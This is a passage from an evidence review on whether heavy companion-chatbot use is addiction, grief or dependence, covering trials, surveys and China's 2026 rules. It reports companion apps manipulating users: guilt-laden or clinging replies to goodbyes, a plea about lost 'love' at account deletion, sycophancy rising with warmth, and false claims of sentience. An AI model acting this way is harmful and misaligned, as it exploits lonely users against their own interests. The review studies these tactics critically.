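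Breaks from social media are an imperfect comparison for losing a chatbot. They can cut people off from human friends as well as the app, so loneliness during a break may not be withdrawal. A feed also has no single character to miss. Craving and restlessness would be easier to compare than sadness, especially if researchers recorded them several times a day and noted what people did instead of using the app or chatbot.

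### When both are present

For people who lose a companion chatbot or see it change, the evidence favours grief over withdrawal. They often want one particular companion back, and imagining an update upset people even when the chatbot remained fully available. This conclusion is moderately secure for relational dependence but doesn't extend to people who lose a work tool. It is still unclear whether people who stop by choice experience grief or withdrawal.

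*What is Digital Attachment?* proposes treating emotional bonds with responsive technology as distinct from digital addiction. The distinction is useful, but one person can have both. A survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* measured emotional attachment to AI and problematic use, including failed attempts to cut back, in the same people. Those who worried more about rejection reported more problematic use, which was partly linked to a stronger attachment to the AI. The survey does not show whether the attachment or the problematic use came first, but its results are a reason to ask about both.

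Daniel, the invented warehouse worker who deleted his companion app four times, had already lost control of his use. If the company shut the app down, he might also grieve for the companion, but his grief would not be further evidence of addiction. His behaviour afterwards would be more informative. If he spent five hours a night with the first new chatbot he found and received a third warning at work, his addiction would have continued after the relationship ended. If he tried other chatbots, found that none could replace her, and slowly went back to football, he would have been grieving.

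## What draws people back, compared with feeds and games

People can return to a companion chatbot because they miss a particular character. Explanations of heavy social media use and gaming rely less on attachment and more on four product features: unpredictable rewards, progress systems such as points and levels, comparison with other people, and endless feeds. The evidence that these features drive heavy use is uneven, and chatbots share only some of them.

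### Unpredictable rewards

The idea of unpredictable rewards comes from gambling. A slot machine pays out at a set average rate, but the number of plays between wins varies. According to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, this kind of schedule quickly produces frequent gambling that is hard to suppress, and frequent gamblers take longer than others to stop once the rewards end. One likely reason is that a player who has lost ten times in a row can't tell whether the machine has stopped paying out or is about to pay again.

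Many writers think social media works like a slot machine. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes how likes, messages and matches arrive at irregular intervals and prompt people to keep refreshing. It also notes that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that such behaviourist research inspired the app's algorithms. But the case is weaker than for slot machines. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms follow a slot machine's schedule, and supports only the looser claim that online feedback is variable and intermittent.

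The best behavioural evidence is about rewards in general. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. It treated posting like a rat's lever press and likes like the food that follows. In its model, posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, so people should post sooner when likes have been coming in faster. This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. In an experiment with 176 people, changing the rate of likes also changed how soon they posted.

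This is good evidence that likes work as rewards. It doesn't show that their unpredictability matters, because the model depends on the average rate of likes. It also covers only posting, and people can spend hours scrolling without posting.

Chatbots are unpredictable too, because the same question can produce different answers. Shen and colleagues cite research that lists this unpredictability among the features that may encourage addictive use. Someone who regenerates a role-play scene twenty times, hoping for a better version, behaves a little like a slot-machine player. But most chatbot replies are at least usable, whereas most plays on a slot machine win nothing.

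Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT appeals to people partly because it is consistent, while other people can be unpredictable and disappointing. A lonely person who writes to it at two in the morning knows they will get a friendly answer. Unpredictable rewards are therefore a poor explanation for most chatbot use, but consistency doesn't make chatbots safe. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Manuali (2025) points out that electronic gambling machines also offer something reliable, an absorbed state that players call "the zone", and that some addicted gamblers play to reach it.

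### Speed, scores, comparison and endless feeds

Besides uncertain rewards, Manuali names three features that probably make an activity more addictive: a short wait for the reward, numerical scores, and striking sights or sounds. None of them is necessary or sufficient. Lotteries, for example, have uncertain cash prizes but are less addictive than slot machines, perhaps because the wait is long and the ticket is dull.

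The evidence that speed draws people back is clearest in gambling. *The irrelevancy of game-type in the acquisition, development, and maintenance* argues that how often people can bet matters more than which game they play, so a lottery with constant draws could be as risky as a slot machine. Chatbots also answer quickly and at any hour, but so do search engines, which suggests that speed matters mainly when it delivers something a person craves.

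Manuali's example for scores is "idle games" such as Cookie Clicker, which are popular even though the player does little except watch a number rise, though popularity is only indirect evidence of addictiveness. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no score, but some companion apps add one. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) recorded what a new user sees in five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Three of them had levels that tracked the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level could unlock more "intimacy". The same three gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky also had leaderboards, slot-machine games and random card draws. A person who can't stop using Linky may be hooked on its game features, in which case gaming criteria would fit quite well.

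Private chats with a chatbot mostly lack social comparison, which may be a relief to people who feel judged on social media. Lindström and colleagues cite earlier research in which the value people placed on likes depended partly on comparison with others. That explains why 50 likes can feel like a failure, but it doesn't explain why someone can't put the phone down.

An endless feed plausibly removes the point at which a reader would naturally stop, but the research on likes doesn't test this. A chat has no natural end either, but nothing more appears until the user writes again. Yankouskaya and colleagues similarly contrast passive internet browsing with active conversation. They also describe a cycle in which people keep asking for a better version because the chatbot can always produce one. A student could spend an evening redrafting a paragraph this way, but would have to ask for each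 draft.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two products had similar reward features and prompts to subscribe. Of the 155 people who finished, 133 answered a follow-up survey four weeks later. By then, 22% of the Replika group were still using the chatbot, while 62% of the games group were still playing.

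This is strong evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about people at high risk, because a group of 65 may not have included any. Continued use also isn't the same as addiction, since millions of people keep playing Wordle without being addicted to it.

The participants hadn't chosen Replika, and people who seek out a chatbot may respond differently. *Living with AI Companions* followed 439 people who already used chatbots. Those who used them more intensively at the start later reported more use for companionship and more self-disclosure. Intensive use may have deepened their involvement, or they may already have wanted company more than the others did.

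### Personal replies, agreement and affection

A feed selects from material that other people have made, usually for a large audience. A chatbot writes each reply for one person. This is the basis of the "AI Genie" idea, that users can get exactly what they want with little effort. Users can also build on their earlier messages. Yankouskaya and colleagues give the example of asking for a teacher's average salary in Hong Kong and then adding "in US dollars, please", without repeating the question.

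The same flexibility makes it easy to get a chatbot to agree. A manager who believes remote work makes teams less productive might ask a chatbot to explain why. The chatbot lists some reasons, the manager asks for more, and neither brings up the evidence on the other side. Yankouskaya and colleagues think people may come to depend on this kind of confirmation. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. Social media can also surround people with opinions they share, but those opinions aren't replies to what the user wrote.

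Simulated affection has no close counterpart in a feed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations, some from people who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. It continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who already intend to chat for a long time may be more likely to flirt.

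### How training can favour flattery

A chatbot can become flattering without anyone intending it. Developers commonly show people alternative replies, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more replies like those. People usually judge the replies after a single short interaction, so they may well prefer a warm one that praises the user's idea, even if the same warmth would be tiresome after three weeks.

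Some developers train on longer-term behaviour instead. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. A separate model predicts from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return, and that prediction becomes part of the training signal. Other signals about the user's welfare limit how the chatbot can raise this predicted likelihood. The researchers argue that people have to come back to benefit, and that greater use of Ash is associated with larger improvements in depression scores.

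Their argument is reasonable for a treatment, since a patient who quits therapy after one session gains little. But a person may return because the chatbot is helping or because they have come to depend on it. The prediction alone can't distinguish the two, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the welfare signals that accompany it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but not always. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed, in an influential theory of drug addiction, that people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less. People who enjoyed a chatbot less each week but found it harder to give up would show a similar pattern.

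In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a large randomised trial. They needed chatbots that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, but as little as possible in anything else. Relationship-seeking behaviour includes joking, expressing simulated emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

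The team controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers. They created thousands of paired replies, one warm and one reserved, and used them to learn the vector. An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, which its layers process one after another. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made reserved replies more likely. Multiplying the vector by a half weakened the effect, so the team could adjust the warmth by degrees.

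The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can override instructions. In simulations, a request such as "act more like a tool" sharply changed the style of an instructed model but barely affected a steered one.

### Four weeks with a warm or reserved chatbot

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a steered version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a chatbot with one of five warmth settings, from fully reserved (−1) to fully warm (+1), and with or without a memory of earlier conversations. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in one session and answered a follow-up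 survey about a month later.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two reserved ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm compared with reserved | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell in general, and faster with warmer models |
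| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose in general, and faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | The comparison adjusts for intentions at the start |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots less over time but felt sadder when the conversations ended. After a single session, by contrast, warmth had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later. The results also support the worry about short-term preferences, since a developer who tested these models only on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much people would later prefer the warm ones.

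Liking for the warm chatbots fell by only about three points in total, though. About half of the drop in their lead over the reserved chatbots came from people growing to like the reserved ones more.

Surprisingly, memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, although people noticed whether it remembered them. A warm chatbot seemed more personalised than a reserved one, even without memory. For this kind of use, feeling known may depend more on the chatbot's tone than on the facts it stores.

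### The 23% with a dependency-like pattern

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at the end of each week.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They describe the last group as showing signals of dependency formation. Warm chatbots made this pattern more common, with a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a reserved one, one more would be expected to show it. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and it fell to 11 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with political conversations with a reserved one.

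The groups depend on whether each person's scores tended to rise or fall, so even a slight change could put someone in the dependency group. The 23.0% is therefore not the share of people who became addicted. The pattern was also common among people with a reserved chatbot. The published odds ratio implies that roughly 21% of them showed it, compared with 25% of those with a warm one.

Another problem is that the trial measured wanting by how sad people were that conversations had finished, which is closer to missing something than to craving it. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Because the trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot and paid them to do it, it couldn't show whether anyone would have used it for longer than they intended, or tried to stop and failed.

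Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session group, though the team hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. People with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with reserved ones, partly because the coldest setting also produced many goodbyes. Some of those people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

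### What doesn't look like addiction

With addictive drugs, a larger dose usually strengthens dependence. In this trial, however, engagement and attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting (+0.5) and were lower at the warmest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very strong displays of emotion, or claims of a human past, put people off.

The trial varied the chatbot's warmth, not the amount of use, so this result doesn't show what happens when people spend more time with a chatbot they like. On the same warmth scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that keeps adjusting its chatbot to please users could end up near the level that draws them most strongly, without the chatbot ever seeming too warm.

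The results for well-being also fit addiction poorly, since addiction involves lasting harm. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. It slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that heavy use may harm people mainly by taking time from better activities. The trial couldn't test this, because ten minutes a day takes little time from anything else.

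The trial also can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. In tests of the steered model, sycophancy rose steadily with warmth, from 37% at a very reserved setting to 89% at a very warm one, though both settings were slightly outside the range participants used. Some of the participants' attachment may therefore have come from being told they were right.

These results are the best evidence so far that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment in ordinary adults. They do not show impaired control.

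### Apps that resist goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives the app a chance to respond just as they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps reply. They held 200 short conversations on each app, using another AI model to write the user's messages, and ended each one with a goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative.

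| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the chatbot, and others hinted at something the user would miss. A few described the character physically holding the user back.

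To test whether this works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. All five manipulative replies they tested kept people longer than a friendly farewell did. The most effective, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, led people to send an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after the friendly farewell. The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. That is true, but the increase was small in absolute terms, since these people stayed for about a minute and a half instead of 16 seconds.

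Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained much of the extra activity. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. So people can stay without enjoying it, but this isn't the same as the craving in addiction. The experiment shows how an app can delay an exit, but not that the delay brings anyone back the next day. The tactic might matter more for someone like Daniel, who has decided to stop but has trouble sticking to it.

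In a further experiment, people who read a possessive or needy reply were much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint about one more thing, which is the tactic that works best, had no such effect, so a company would have little commercial reason to drop it.

Some apps also make an emotional appeal when people try to leave for good. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to users deleting their accounts. It warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and their memories together. A game might similarly warn a departing player about lost points, but this message presents closing an account as ending a relationship. Rauh and colleagues told each of the five apps they tested that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Most responded with sadness or asked them to explain, and Nomi's character begged them not to go.

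Manipulative design isn't limited to companion apps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test called DarkBench, in which about half of conversations across 14 models contained "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer users against their own interests. These patterns include much more than resisting goodbyes, so the figure doesn't show how often general-purpose assistants try to keep people talking.

### Subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases

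Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues argue that more use raises revenue from all three. That is broadly right, but each rewards a somewhat different kind of use.

Rauh and colleagues found that every time a user opened a chat in HiWaifu, the app played an unskippable full-screen video advert. An app funded this way earns more from ten short visits than from one long conversation, so its developer, like a social network's, has a reason to encourage people to keep checking.

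With a flat subscription, the company pays for the computing behind every reply, but a subscriber who talks all night pays no more than one who talks for ten minutes. The ideal customer uses the app lightly but can't bear to cancel, so the company has less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to encourage attachment. Replika, for example, showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens.

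In-app purchases most resemble gambling, since a company can earn more each time a user wants something. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had their own virtual currency, which makes it harder to track real spending. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see what the character remembered about them got an offer to upgrade instead.

How an app earns its money doesn't fully predict whether it manipulates users who try to leave. Of the six apps in the goodbye test, the two that did so most often showed advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five that used manipulation. Flourish, the only app without paid extras, used no manipulation. But Flourish is also a public benefit corporation whose app is designed for mental wellness, so its purpose may explain the result better than its finances do.

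## Whether chatbot use causes the distress of heavy users

People who use chatbots heavily for company tend to be lonelier and more depressed than people who don't. The chatbot may be worsening their distress, or unhappy people may be using it to cope, in which case heavy use is a symptom and not a separate disorder. Kardefelt-Winther and other critics of gaming research argued much the same about players who spend whole nights online because the rest of their lives is going badly.

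The difference matters to a doctor, because if the chatbot use drives a patient's depression, treating only the depression leaves the cause in place.

### Two causal stories and a loop

A student who moves to a new city and knows nobody might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Another student, who has plenty of friends, might start chatting for fun, turn down invitations, and have nobody to call by spring. If a researcher surveyed them both in May, each would report using the chatbot three hours a day and feeling very lonely, so their answers wouldn't show whether the loneliness came before the chatbot use or after it.

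A survey at a single point in time can't show whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads to chatbot use, even with a larger sample or a stronger correlation. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and using chatbots mainly for companionship among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed. Either direction of causation could produce that correlation, and so could a third factor such as losing a job, which leaves a person miserable and with more free time.

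Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social contacts start using a companion chatbot, see even less of other people, and become lonelier.

Such a loop can level off, so evidence that it exists is not enough to show that it causes severe harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one extra point of loneliness on a ten-point scale leads someone to chat for 12 more minutes a day, and that those 12 minutes add a tenth of a point of loneliness. The next round adds a hundredth of a point, and the total increase settles at about 1.11 points. Loneliness would keep growing only if each round added at least as much as the one before.

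Like other single surveys, the Gallup survey of young people does not establish cause and effect. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers could not determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

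At least three quarters of the companion users in the survey must have had a strong in-person friendship, because about 93% of all respondents had one and 33% used AI as a companion. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and chatbots were not the usual way of coping. People who scrolled when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person.

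### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known attempt to separate cause from correlation is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fang and colleagues (2025) reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of roughly 110 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

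Reports of the trial often mix up four kinds of comparison, only one of which rests fully on random assignment. The third row of the table draws on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI's researchers published alongside the trial.

| Comparison | Did random assignment decide it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the study with the start | No | Participants were less lonely on average |
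| Types of voice and conversation | Yes | No significant differences |
| The same types, among people with equal time on the chatbot | Only in part | Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users; personal conversations went with more loneliness but less dependence |
| More daily use with less | No, participants chose | Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent |

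Adjusting for time undermines the random assignment, so the third row is not a purely experimental result. If an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, someone who spends ten minutes a day talking to it may be an average user, while someone who spends ten minutes a day typing to a chatbot may be unusually keen. The adjusted comparison is then between different kinds of users.

The finding in the last row attracted most of the headlines. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the result. But the adjustment can't account for events during the month. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week, for example, will probably talk to the chatbot more and finish the study lonelier. Fang was wary of people concluding from the trial that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study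 finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

The trial also cannot show that the chatbot caused the average fall in loneliness, because it had no comparison group that went without one. People who join a study at a low point often feel better a month later anyway.

Participants also used the chatbot lightly, averaging a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial is therefore decent evidence that making a chatbot's voice more engaging doesn't do much harm within a month of light use, but it provides almost no evidence about people who talk to one for five hours a night.

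### How few people use ChatGPT for emotional support

Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside the trial. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, their data included about 3 million conversations by 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode over three months. They used software to search these conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or using pet names. They found that very few people used ChatGPT for emotional conversations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

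The emotional use they did find came disproportionately from a small group. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence summary on an app maker's website, adds that the heaviest users showed signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. The researchers also surveyed just over 4,000 users. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring results, but this pattern isn't especially flattering to the company.

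*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is a share of messages, not people. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week about spreadsheets and two about wanting to leave a marriage would match that figure almost exactly, even though the messages about the marriage may matter more to them.

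OpenAI points out that averages can hide harm to such a small group. If 1% of users became 10 points lonelier on a 100-point scale, the average would move by a tenth of a point. A trial of 981 people would probably include about ten of these users, and no standard analysis would detect the effect.

Heavy users may not all have gone looking for company. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for emotional support within a few days, often without intending to. This slightly complicates the explanation that people use chatbots heavily to cope with existing distress, because they may learn that a chatbot is comforting before they need comfort.

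### Following people over time

Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can at least show what tends to come first. The usual method, a cross-lagged model, predicts a person's loneliness at the second survey from their loneliness and chatbot use at the first, and predicts their later chatbot use from the same two measures. If people use chatbots to cope with loneliness and that use doesn't affect how lonely they are, earlier loneliness should predict later use but not the reverse. If use also makes them lonelier, each should predict the other.

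Huang and colleagues used this method on their two surveys of Chinese adolescents, conducted a semester apart. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Two motives for using AI, escaping from problems and seeking company, partly explained the link. Using AI for entertainment or as a tool did not explain it. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary.

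The result favours the coping explanation, but two surveys are weak evidence for it. With only two, a model can't separate changes within a teenager from lasting differences between teenagers. An anxious boy may always score higher on dependence than a calm classmate, even if his anxiety never increased his dependence. One semester may also be too short for lost friendships to show up as depression.

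For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the longest study so far, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. They measured loneliness with both a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and a broader scale of social connection.

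| Study and measure of distress | Did distress predict later use? | Did use predict later distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression | Yes (AI dependence) | No |
| Western adults, emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Western adults, social connection | Yes | No |

Distress came before heavier use in every row, and the reverse order appeared in only one. Dunn's explanation for the difference, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a chatbot can affect how isolated someone feels this season without changing their more stable view of how connected they are. That is plausible, but imprecise measurement could also explain it. A single question measures loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for the first answer leaves some of the earlier loneliness unaccounted for, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect may include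 the effect of that remaining loneliness.

Other details call for caution. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. If most people were in an accelerating loop, that average should have risen, although a few individuals could still have been in one.

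A third study surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Moen's summary suggests that chatbots can both reduce and increase loneliness. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Only students who already had strong support from other people got the offsetting benefit.

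### Experiments on use itself

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, several experiments have varied whether people use a chatbot at all. Their short-term results favour chatbots. In a week-long experiment that Moen also summarises, De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than people in a control condition on four of the seven days. The experiment measured how people felt straight afterwards, so something that gives only temporary relief might also have done well.

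Over two or three weeks, the benefit mostly disappears. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. In a two-week experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), students chatted daily with a caring chatbot called Sam, texted a first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. They completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and chatting with Sam reduced it no more than writing in the journal did.

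These experiments found little benefit and no general harm. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no general harm. Three or four weeks of short sessions may be too little use to damage a friendship.

The clearest experimental sign of harm comes from a study of 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used AI most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day break, the 14-day break slightly reduced loneliness and increased both the number of people participants met in person and the time they spent socialising. Some participants wrote that they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, and asking for help can also start a conversation.

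This is evidence that using AI assistants can make people a little lonelier, and it supports the displacement explanation. It isn't conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a digital detox to do them good, and the first result was only modestly significant (p = 0.03). The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after people returned to AI, perhaps because they kept up their new social habits or because their expectations influenced their answers.

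The experiment also tested ordinary users, not distressed ones. Taking a chatbot away from someone who has nobody else might have the opposite effect.

### Feeling better with fewer friends

A person's mental health can improve while their social life gets worse. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reported in September on research that found this pattern. The research covered Replika users and appeared in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, according to a summary in the Russian online newspaper Век, *ИИ-помощники улучшают психическое здоровье, но наносят вред офлайн-связям* (2026). Users felt supported but lost contact with people offline, especially Generation Z users.

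The words "boost" and "damaging" imply causation, which a comparison of users can't establish. Unless researchers assign people to Replika at random, the same pattern would appear if people whose friendships were already fading took up the app and found it comforting. But if the app does comfort people while weakening their friendships, a questionnaire about mood would miss the harm. A woman could feel calmer every month while her friends gradually stop calling, and she might not notice until she needs their help.

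### Who seems vulnerable

The most obvious group is people with little human support, who missed out on the compensating benefit in the study of Chinese college students. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper by researchers in Singapore who argue that well-connected people can use a companion to practise for human relationships, while isolated people risk using it as a replacement. The idea is persuasive, but nobody has tested it on the people it matters to most. Dunn calls research on severely lonely people urgent because researchers do not yet know whether chatbots help or harm them.

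Personality and motive also seem to matter. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who became attached more easily in human relationships, and those who trusted the chatbot more, tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who more strongly wanted to connect were more likely to see Replika as human, and that those who saw it that way reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends.

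Montag and Becker cite research that found using AI to compensate for bad feelings was associated with social anxiety and problematic use. Using it to become more competent was associated with higher self-esteem and more social support. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* adds younger age and male gender as risk factors for addictive or compulsive use.

Most of these are traits of people who score high on dependence, which is only limited evidence that the traits make people more vulnerable to harm. An anxious person may use a chatbot more than a relaxed person without being harmed more by each hour of use. To show that anxious people are more vulnerable, researchers would have to find that the same amount of use harms them more. Montag and Becker also emphasise that genes, personality, stress and social support all contribute to mental illness, so chatbot use alone is unlikely to explain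 why anyone becomes ill.

### What this means for calling it an addiction

The evidence that distress leads to heavier chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Heavy users could still be addicted, since many alcoholics also drink to cope. But the evidence undermines a common argument for calling them addicted, which is that they must be suffering from their use because they are so much more depressed and lonely than other people. Brand and colleagues require that the problems come from the behaviour itself, which a correlation with depression can't show. The small effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation, but it doesn't show that anyone had lost control of their use.

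Even if loneliness and chatbot use were proven to reinforce each other, that would not show that heavy users are addicted, because both models of addiction such as I-PACE and ordinary accounts of avoidance predict such a loop. For example, someone who stays at home because they fear parties gets out of practice with people and fears the next party more, but they are not addicted to staying at home.

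Clinicians would be safer basing a diagnosis on consequences they can trace to chatbot use. Daniel, the invented warehouse worker, was lonely before he downloaded his companion app, so his loneliness is weak evidence of what the app has done to him. His two warnings for missing work are better evidence, provided he missed those shifts because he had been up all night talking to the chatbot and not because he was too depressed to get out of bed. His doctor would learn more from a sleep diary and a few questions about those mornings than from another loneliness score.

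## Whether time limits and other borrowed remedies fit chatbots

People who think heavy chatbot use can be an addiction tend to favour remedies that restrict or interrupt it, such as time limits, break reminders and therapy for impaired control. Critics of the label would rather treat whatever the person is coping with, and leave alone users who come to no harm. If dependence on LLMs is a separate kind of problem, the remedy may be to change what people depend on, for example by making a companion chatbot less affectionate or having an employee write some reports unaided. The same patient could need all three kinds of remedy. Lawmakers have mostly adopted the first kind, and China is the clearest example.

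### China's rules on companion chatbots

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction, so a programmer can use a coding assistant all day without a reminder.

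The boundary is harder to draw for a general-purpose assistant that some people use for company. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to classify conversations instead of products. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and its style shows structured empathy. The rules could then apply to an assistant when a user brings up a divorce, but not when the same user asks it to fix a spreadsheet. This matches how people use chatbots, but it may leave a loophole, because a very warm chatbot with no emotion-recognition feature might meet only the last condition.

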